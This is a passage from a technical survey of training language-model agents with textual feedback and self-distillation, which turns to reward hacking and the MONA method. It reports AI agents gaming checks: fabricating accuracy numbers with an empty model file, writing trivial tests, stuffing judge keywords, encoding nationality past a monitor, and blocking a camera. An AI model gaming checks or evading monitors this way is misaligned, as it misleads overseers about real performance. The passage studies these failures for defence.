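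The method's overall lead of 16 points comes mostly from ScienceWorld, where it leads by 37 points. On WebShop it trails by two. Yang and colleagues write that they sampled 350 of their training tasks from the ScienceWorld *test* set, which may be a mistake in the paper. If it isn't, and those tasks overlap with the 200 used for testing, then the critic learned from critiques based on expert solutions to some of the test tasks. That would make the ScienceWorld gain, the largest in the table, also the least reliable.

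## Distilling feedback into the model token by token

Training on revised actions takes a lot of compute because the model must first generate every revision. *Self-distillation* skips the revision. The model processes its existing attempt again with the feedback in its prompt, and the trainer compares each token's probability with and without the feedback. Training then moves the probabilities without feedback towards those with it.

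Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced the version that most later work tests or modifies, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

### An advantage for every token

SDPO turns an attempt into a weight update as follows:

1. The model attempts a task x and produces a text y.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, f can include that attempt.
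3. A copy of the model, the *self-teacher*, reads x and f and then goes through y. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token.
4. The trainer moves the probabilities of the model without feedback (the *student*) towards the self-teacher's.

The last step minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, summed over the positions in y:

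$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

The trainer holds the self-teacher fixed during the update. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues show that this is a policy gradient with an unusual advantage. For a possible next token v at position t, it is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

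If a token's probability is 0.6 without the feedback and 0.1 with it, its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. In the exchange task, suppose the feedback is "The shop allows one modification per order, and the customer wants two exchanges." Just before the premature call, the probabilities might be:

| The next token starts | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the modifying call | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
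| a question about other items | 0.04 | 0.80 | +3.00 |
| anything else | 0.36 | 0.10 | −1.28 |

GRPO assigns one value to the whole run, so it would penalize the correct account lookup as much as the premature call. With SDPO, the lookup's advantage is close to zero because the feedback gives no reason to change it. SDPO also gives the question a positive advantage even though the agent never asked it, whereas GRPO can only reward actions the agent has tried.

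This helps only to a limited extent with new behaviour. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that the student's own probability for each token scales the push on that token. If the agent in this example asked the question 0.04% of the time instead of 4%, the push towards asking it would be about fifty times smaller.

SDPO makes one more pass over each existing attempt and needs no extra attempts. The feedback can be any text, so it could include a critic's comments as well as error messages, but Hübotter and colleagues' main experiments used error messages and successful attempts, without a critic.

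### Results on code and single tool calls

SDPO's clearest gain came on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems. The feedback was the error message or failed test, plus a successful attempt if the group contained one. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score.

The type of feedback mattered a lot. After 60 training steps, the same model scored:

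| Feedback given to the self-teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the model did not beat GRPO's final score. Most of the advantage depended on the model having already solved the problem at least once. Including the failed attempt in the prompt made the self-teacher more likely to repeat it.

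Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token advantages into a single number per attempt. This did worse than using a separate advantage for each token but still beat GRPO, so the gain came partly from the content of the feedback and partly from assigning credit to individual tokens.

Their "tool use" test is much narrower than the name suggests. In ToolAlpaca, the model reads a description of a tool and a user's request, then writes the right call. It has no conversation to manage and no later steps. The feedback was another successful attempt, with no critiques or error messages. These are the best scores within one and five hours of training, in percent:

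| Training | Qwen3-8B, 1 hour | 5 hours | Olmo3-7B, 1 hour | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 65.0 |
| SDPO | 68.0 | 68.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

SDPO led after an hour with both models. After five hours, it led by 0.8 points with one model and trailed by 2.9 points with the other. This is evidence that SDPO learns faster, but hardly that it produces a better final agent.

The method also relies on the model understanding the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO on coding grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the smallest Qwen3 model, mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked much better than SDPO alone.

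### The coding gain on new problems

SDPO's coding experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Hübotter and colleagues held back half of each problem's test cases, which guards against programs that fit only the visible tests, but a model that memorized a solution would still score well.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with half of the problems kept out of training. On these unseen problems, accuracy changed by the following number of points over 200 training steps, averaged over four runs:

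| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

They also reproduced the original result. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO at 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues made their comparison, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen models. The 48.8% is therefore a valid measure of how quickly a model learns a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model will do on others.

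On ToolAlpaca, Qwen3-8B scored 57.9% before training, 53.5% at the end of training with SDPO, and 66.3% with GRPO, so SDPO made it worse. The difference from the earlier 68.5% may be partly because Hübotter and colleagues reported the best score during training, while Adhinarta and colleagues reported the score at the end.

Training with SDPO on science questions from one subject also lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. In the worst case, SDPO training on physics cut tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to 12.5%, although the four runs varied widely.

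To see why, Adhinarta and colleagues compared the direction of each method's update with the direction that would most increase reward on unseen coding problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. GRPO's updates were very noisy, while SDPO's were almost identical from one run to the next. Self-distillation therefore gave a steady signal, as intended, but for this model the signal pointed in the wrong direction. The measurement covers only the start of training, and the result for the 14B model was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

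They also tested On-Policy Self-Distillation, a related method whose self-teacher is given a reference solution to each maths problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% when the self-teacher had the right solution, 65.1% when it had the solution to a different problem and 65.3% when it had none. These scores are nearly equal, so the gain must come from something other than the solution. When they tested the students without extended reasoning, most of the gain came from imitating a teacher that reasoned at length.

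### A teacher that never hesitates

Feedback can also make the self-teacher too confident. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7B reasoning model different amounts of help on 100 maths problems and counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its answers:

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words |
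|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final solution without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The more the prompt revealed, the less often the model produced hesitation words such as "wait". That makes sense when the prompt contains the solution, but a model without the solution needs these words because it often corrects a mistake after producing one.

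Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the training answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them while looking at the solution. Correctness alone therefore doesn't make an answer good training data.

SDPO showed the same pattern. With the full solution as feedback, it cut the model's AIME 2024 performance by about 40%, while GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Performance still fell, but by less, when the self-teacher received only the final solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports the explanation with a more direct test. Fine-tuning the same type of model on its own reasoning, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, lowered its AIME 2024 score from 50%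 to 30%.

Kim and colleagues argue that SDPO did so well on chemistry because a narrow set of similar tasks lets a model learn a short, confident route to the answer. Dropping the hesitation does little harm on such tasks, but it hurts when the problems vary or the test goes beyond the training data. Adhinarta and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since SDPO led on chemistry questions and lost accuracy elsewhere.

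In customer service, asking "anything else?" serves the same purpose as "wait". Suppose the self-teacher is given a successful run of the exchange task in which the customer named a blue lamp as the other item. Because the run already contains the answer, the self-teacher doesn't need to ask about other items. It may give a higher probability to putting the lamp straight into the tool call than to asking, and the student would learn to guess, as it would from an unfair critique. The feedback in the first table avoids this by giving the rule and the customer's own words, both of which the agent had already seen.

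### The collapse of a search agent

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) tested the method on multi-step agents in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* In their July 2026 experiments, Qwen2.5-3B answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia, with up to four turns and five attempts per question. If any attempt succeeded, the self-teacher had a successful one in its context while processing the others. The feedback was therefore a complete run, including search results, and never a critique.

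Training collapsed, and the share of correct answers stayed near zero for most of the 200 steps, with a brief recovery around step 180. Adding the self-distillation loss to GRPO also made GRPO perform worse.

A weak self-teacher can't explain this, because the self-teacher often did better than the student when Yang and colleagues let it answer questions itself. The student didn't learn that ability and fell into what they call *decoding collapse*, writing reasoning and searches that looked varied but followed a few templates with little connection to the question. The collapse also reinforced itself, because fewer successes meant fewer runs to show the self-teacher and fewer attempts with any training signal.

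They blame inconsistent guidance, which has two causes. The self-teacher shares the student's weights, so each update to the student also changes its target. And a self-teacher that has read a successful run behaves as if the evidence were already found, while the student still has to find it. In a search task, the self-teacher may therefore favor tokens that give the answer when the student should usually search again.

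One of their published prompts shows how misleading a successful run can be. The question asks which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles. The self-teacher is given a run, under the heading "Correct solution", in which the agent searches once, gets three passages about one of the players, and guesses correctly that he won more without learning anything about the other.

Slowing down the self-teacher helped. Yang and colleagues made it a moving average of the student's past weights, so that it moved only 5% of the way towards the student at each step. Hübotter and colleagues had found something similar on code, where an unregularized self-teacher reached 36.1% and a slowly updated one 49.3%. For the search agent, the average scores on seven question sets were:

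| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.114 |
| Self-distillation with a slow self-teacher | 0.206 |
| Distillation from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.274 |
| GRPO on the outcome reward | 0.348 |

The slow self-teacher prevented a permanent collapse, but GRPO gained about two and a half times as much over the untrained model. GRPO also beat distillation from a larger model, and further training the GRPO agent with that larger teacher lowered its score to 0.287. In these experiments, token-by-token guidance from either teacher was clearly worse than a pass-or-fail reward.

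The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than the evidence for the failure. The slow self-teacher shows that changing weights were part of the problem. Yang and colleagues' best evidence for the effect of the prompt is that the larger teacher also trained the student less well when its prompt included a successful run. They didn't test a self-teacher that read a critique or a successful run with the answer removed, which would have shown more directly whether knowing the answer caused the problem. The student was also a small base model, and Hübotter and colleagues would expect self-distillation to work poorly for such models.

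### How a better teacher can lower the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that moving a student towards a better teacher with SDPO's loss doesn't guarantee that the student improves, even under ideal conditions.

Their counterexample has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two columns show how each probability changes per unit of step size, for a very small step. One column uses SDPO's loss and the other a loss called forward cross-entropy:

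| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with SDPO's loss | Change with forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.128 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.643 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.515 | +0.15 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.194 | +0.05 |

The teacher earns more reward on average, yet the step with SDPO's loss makes the student worse. That loss depends on the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities for each action. The student takes the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher, so the update sharply reduces that action's probability. Most of the removed probability goes to the bad action, which the student already takes half the time.

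The exchange example shows a milder version of this. "Anything else" has an advantage of −1.28, which is above the student's probability-weighted average of −1.42. An ideal small step therefore makes these other actions more likely, even though the feedback had lowered their probability from 0.36 to 0.10.

The same problem can occur on pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose 45% of a student's attempts succeed with one approach, 5% succeed with another, and the rest fail. After reading a successful run of the second approach, the self-teacher succeeds with that approach 55% of the time and with the first 1% of the time. Its overall success rate is 56%, compared with the student's 50%, but a small step with SDPO's loss lowers the student's success rate. Service tasks often have several acceptable solutions, so showing the self-teacher just one of them carries this risk.

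The proof concerns a single step. A student that matched the teacher exactly would earn the teacher's reward, but in practice the self-teacher keeps changing, so the student may never match it. SDPO's experiments also used a more symmetric divergence for stability, but Agrawal and colleagues' general result covers that version too.

Their remedy, DistIL, replaces the loss at each position with forward cross-entropy:

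$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

π_T is the self-teacher's probability for token v, given the feedback and the text so far. An ideal small step of size η then moves the student straight towards the teacher, and the reward changes by

$$J(\pi_{\theta'})-J(\pi_\theta)=\eta\,\Delta+O(\eta^2)$$

where Δ is the teacher's lead in expected reward. If the teacher is better, the student improves. The guarantee assumes that the situations the student meets stay the same during the step and that the student's weights can represent a move in the teacher's direction. It doesn't help if reading the feedback makes the teacher worse.

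DistIL also differs from SDPO in how it assigns credit over time. SDPO adjusts each token according to the disagreement between student and teacher at that position. DistIL adds a term for their disagreement at later positions, so it discourages tokens that lead to it. In the exchange task, a strong disagreement at the failed second call would also count against the first call.

Agrawal and colleagues support this change with a two-step problem in which SDPO's type of update stays at a reward of 1/3 and the full update reaches 2/5. This example is less convincing than the first. The teacher also earns 1/3, so the student isn't learning anything useful from the teacher. The full update avoids one opening action because student and teacher disagree about what to do after it, and the reward happens to favour one of the alternatives. If the reward had favoured the avoided action, the same update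 would have lowered the student's reward to 1/5.

In experiments on four science subjects, DistIL had the best average accuracy after five hours:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 71.9% |

On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. The coding test followed SDPO's setup, so it shares the weakness of testing on the training problems. A fairer experiment trained models on 738 maths problems that a small model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO had no successes to learn from and left the models unchanged. DistIL, whose self-teacher read the correct solutions, raised Qwen3-4B from 50.3% to 55.3% on the separate AIME 2025 competition, while SDPO scored 49.6%. None of these tasks requires an agent to act over several steps, so it is unknown whether DistIL would have prevented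 the search agent's failure.

### From error messages to reflections

All these methods work best when the self-teacher can read a successful attempt. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They gave the model only one attempt per task at each update, so SDPO's self-teacher had to rely on the feedback from that attempt. SDPO barely improved performance on tasks that the model initially almost always failed.

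Zhang and colleagues blame error messages, which rarely identify the decision that caused the failure. Their method, Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation (RESD), adds more informative material to the self-teacher's prompt. After a failure, the model writes a *reflection* that identifies the likely cause and a correction. It then adds any general lesson to a *playbook*, which carries over to later tasks. In later reflections, the model marks each entry as helpful, harmful or neutral, and the program deletes entries that do more harm than good. If the model has already solved the same problem, the prompt can also include that solution.

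In one task, the model had to write a program that accepts a sequence of coloured symbols if it contains the pattern BRBR. The first program referred to a state that didn't exist, and the reflection turned the error into a syntax rule. The second rejected any sequence that started with another colour, so the playbook gained a rule to skip such symbols. The third applied that rule too broadly and looped forever when the symbols ran out, and a more precise rule fixed this. The share of test cases passed went from 0% to 84%, 96% and 100% over four updates.

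The average success rates show how much the extra text helped:

| Task | Untrained | SDPO | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching programs | 0.4% | 1.0% | 35.8% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Tagging financial reports | 39.3% | 40.9% | 53.7% |

On the pattern task, removing the reflections lowered the share of test cases passed from 77% to 51%. Removing the playbook or the stored solutions lowered it to about 60%. The reflections therefore made the largest difference, but RESD learns from successes, once they appear, as well as from failures.

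This is the best evidence for giving written critiques to a self-teacher, because the reflection explains the error much as a critic would. It comes from programming and text tagging, where the environment reports exactly which test failed. A customer-service run that ends with a score of 0 gives the model much less to reflect on.

Early in training, RESD improved faster than GRPO while using one attempt per task instead of GRPO's eight, though generating the reflections and playbook entries also takes compute. RESD became less stable later, and its performance on the easy simulation task declined after about step 60. Zhang and colleagues suggest using reflections until the agent succeeds fairly often, then switching to GRPO, which by then has enough successes to learn from.

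Armandpour and colleagues offer a reason for that order. They estimated, token by token, whether a teacher's guidance pointed towards actions that lead to success. For Qwen3-1.7B on reading questions, the guidance was slightly useful on failed attempts (average cosine similarity 0.058) and close to random on successful ones (0.001). But Zhang and colleagues found that also training on successful attempts raised SDPO's score on financial tagging from 40.9% to 50.3%, so leaving them out isn't a safe general rule.

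No single form of feedback is always best either. In Armandpour and colleagues' tests, summarizing the correct solution nearly doubled the similarity for the 1.7B model but slightly reduced it for a 0.6B model, which apparently needed every step.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) has the most relevant experimental design for customer service. It trains an agent on τ-bench retail tasks, using the agent's own reflections to guide a very slowly updated self-teacher, and tests it on airline tasks as well. Its baselines include GRPO, a self-teacher that reads a successful run, and a self-teacher that reads only the outcome. These comparisons separate the value of a reflection from the value of seeing a solution, which the search-agent experiments couldn't do.

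### Hints in a deployed coding agent

At least one company has used textual feedback this way in a product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the company's coding agent on runs that can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so the reward does little to discourage it.

In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. The trainer goes back to the message with the faulty call and inserts a short hint, "Reminder: Available tools…", followed by the list. With the hint in view, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid tool. The trainer then moves the student, which is the model without the hint, towards those probabilities for that message only. Reinforcement learning on the whole run continues alongside.

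This is probably safer than the setup in the search-agent experiments. The hint applies to one message, so it can't distort the rest of the run. A tool-calling agent also normally has the list of available tools in its prompt already, so the hint draws attention to the list without revealing anything the student would have to guess.

Cursor reports using the method for a range of behaviours, from coding style to how the agent communicates. Composer 2.5 shows that the method can work within a large training run, but how much it contributed is unknown, because Cursor doesn't report how the model would have performed without the hints. Cursor also changed other parts of the training, including using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

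## How agents exploit task checks and critics

An agent can also learn to earn a good training signal without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *real time rl for composer* describes an example from Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples never earned a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples don't update the model, so the habit probably spread because failed attempts made valid calls less likely, which left more probability for invalid ones. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

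Faulty outcome checks and faulty critics reward different mistakes. The check rewards every step of any run that ends in the right state, while the critic rewards steps that look good, whether or not they help.

### Passing the check without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by simply ending the conversation. The airline success rates in the CAST tables range from 9.5% to 32.5%, so if the tasks are the same, all of those agents did worse than one that does nothing. Training such an agent on outcome rewards could raise its score considerably by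 teaching it to give up.

The check also ignores what happens along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 read τ-bench runs by three models together with the rules and the reference solution. They disqualified a successful run if the agent broke a rule, misstated a rule or a fact, claimed an action it hadn't taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. On retail tasks, this changed the results as follows:

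| Agent | Success | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Across retail and airline tasks, 27% to 78% of successful runs contained a violation, depending on the model. The paper's manual check of all 131 such airline runs confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Some violations are minor, but a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. The figures show how much bad conduct an outcome reward would reinforce, but not that training caused the violations, because the models weren't trained on this reward.

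*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks that they can solve honestly but that also offer shortcuts. One task asks the agent to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The automatic check tests only whether the report contains the right kinds of numbers and whether a model file exists. DeepSeek-R1-Zero passed by making up plausible numbers and saving an empty file.

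That model took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, the highest rate among the 13 models. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining but had mostly supervised training afterwards, took them in 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The percentages presumably count something smaller than whole tasks, such as individual steps, because Thaman describes 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks per model, and 0.6% of 75 is less than one.

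Closing the shortcuts cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering task success. Instructions seem to do much less. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid.

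### Pleasing the critic

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the scores it received from a language-model judge. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with stock text full of them. This raised the scores without adding any information. The optimizer changed only the prompt, but training the agent's weights on the same scores would reward the same behavior.

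That system's judge had looked reliable in a small test, but it made enough errors on a larger set to give an optimizer plenty of room to exploit it. After its prompt was tuned on 15 cases, the judge matched human labels on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 12 original matches still held, the judge was right on 16 of the other 39 cases, or 41%.

Critics of individual steps have the same weakness. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards a coding agent when a judge finds signs of good working habits, such as repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. An agent can imitate this habit by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The remedy is a set of programmed checks that give −1 for repeated or empty commands and 0 otherwise. These checks never give a positive score, so an agent can't collect points from them.

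Research agents can also call tools without using the results, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) names *tool-call hacking*. One example in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is an agent that runs a search and then guesses the answer from memory. A penalty for unnecessary calls wouldn't catch this if the question required a search. In customer service, a critic that favors careful confirmation could teach an agent to ask "anything else?" after every message.

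### When the judge's score stops tracking success

When an agent trains on a judge's score, its true success often improves at first. Later the score keeps rising while success stalls or falls, a pattern called *over-optimization*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school maths problems, with a small language model as the judge. The judge's score climbed sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge, even though the judge's prompt included the correct answer.

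Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training tasks and badly on new ones by the same measure. With over-optimization, the measure is wrong, so the score can rise on new tasks as well. Testing the agent on unseen tasks therefore won't reveal the problem if the same judge scores them.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score J as

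$$J = R_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where R_true is the real quality of the work, B is what the judge's biases add and ε is random error. Reward hacking means that the average of B rises during training while the average of R_true doesn't. The difficulty is that a developer sees only J.

A second critic helps because both critics score the same work. Subtracting one score from the other removes R_true and leaves

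$$J_1 - J_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

If an agent trains on one critic's scores and the gap between those scores and a second critic's keeps growing, the agent is probably exploiting a bias that the second critic doesn't share. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment of this kind, in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model on one reward model's scores. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

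The second critic can't detect a bias that both critics share, so it should use a different underlying model and prompt. It should also stay out of training, or the agent may learn to please both. A held-out outcome check, meaning one that the agent never trains on, covers some of the remaining cases. Thaman's grader, for instance, recomputes results on hidden data outside the agent's reach. Together, the three measurements help to narrow down the cause:

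| Training critic | Second critic | Held-out success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The agent is improving |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The agent is exploiting the training critic |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | The two critics share a bias |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | The second critic is wrong, or the agent is exploiting the outcome check |

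A person has to read some runs to settle the last case. The held-out set must also be large enough to detect small drops. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points between checkpoints may be noise.

A language model can also look for exploits directly. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploits on programming problems with clear specifications. Other researchers have had less success, especially on larger codebases.

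### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

All of these remedies depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method meant to work even when nobody notices. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward plus all later rewards. MONA trains step i only on

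$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer looks ahead. The overseer must predict the step's consequences without observing them.

Suppose a customer-service agent writes a case note, and a critic later relies on that note when it judges a refund. The critic's scores might be:

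| Case note | Score for the note | Score for the later refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Misleading | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours the misleading note because it leads to a higher total reward, but MONA favours the accurate one because the refund's score never reaches the step that wrote the note. The critic doesn't need to recognize the scheme, as long as it doesn't rate the misleading note higher than the accurate one. The argument for step-by-step approval being safer than outcome reward is that the agent gains nothing from setting up a plan unless each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in its own right.

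### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but passed more of the held-out tests.

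The second task was to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. By construction, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without nationality is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

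The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, so its summaries must have conveyed nationality in some form. A monitor that penalized any reference to nationality on a scale from 0 to 1 gave an average penalty below 0.002. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

The third task was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could score twice by first blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original project's released data, ordinary training led to this exploit 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

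These tasks demonstrate the mechanism well, but Farquhar and colleagues designed them so that the highest-reward strategy was a bad one. In a further experiment with two bidding agents, ordinary training didn't produce the collusion the researchers expected, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### Good plans the overseer doesn't understand

MONA gives up some measured reward almost by definition. The designers wanted that loss in the loan task, but it is a drawback when an unfamiliar plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' view would have discouraged it. The experiments don't measure how often MONA would miss good plans like this on useful tasks.

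MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. This condition is hard to meet because the overseer has to predict that reward accurately.

In the exchange task, a critic that doesn't account for the second item will approve the premature modifying call. An outcome reward would eventually discourage the call, since runs that contain it keep failing. Under MONA, the later error can't affect the call's score, so the agent will keep making the mistake until someone improves the critic. A developer can read the failed runs and add the one-modification rule to the critic's instructions. This is slower than relying on an outcome reward, but a person understands the problem before the agent is trained to avoid it.

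Heath replaced the grid world's ideal approval signal with a learned one. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. An agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to build a good overseer than of safety.

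MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits. An agent can still mislead the critic with one message, and longer steps give it more room to do so. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems unless even rare disguised failures are unacceptable. Otherwise, they would improve monitoring first.

### Whether written critiques keep the protection

Written critiques of individual steps provide the same protection only if later rewards never affect earlier steps and the critic's judgments don't depend on observed results. Farquhar and colleagues tested the second condition by having a frozen model make the loan decision and using the result as approval for the summary. Reward hacking returned, even though later rewards still didn't affect earlier steps.

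The main critique methods each break at least one condition:

| Method | How outcomes reach the agent |
|---|---|
| TARL | The trainer adds step scores to the final reward and applies the total to the whole run |
| CAST | The agent imitates only runs that scored 1 |
| ECHO and ICRL | The final score trains the agent, and the critic's reward depends on the agent's next attempt |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | The agent imitates every revised action, but the critic learns from how runs end |
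| Cursor's hints | Reinforcement learning on the whole run continues alongside the hints |

Filtering runs, as CAST does, may look milder than training on a reward. But imitating only an agent's own successful runs follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

with R equal to 1 or 0, which is the policy gradient on the outcome reward without a baseline. If an early step sets up an exploit that passes the final check, filtering reinforces that step. CAST's critic could block the step before it runs, but only by recognizing it as wrong, and MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't.

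When critic scores are added to an outcome reward, a violation can raise the total reward even if the critic detects and penalizes it. Under TARL's formula, a ten-step run with no mistakes that still fails earns 5. If one major violation would turn that failure into a success, the total becomes 10 + 4.5 − 5 = 9.5, so training favours the run with the violation.

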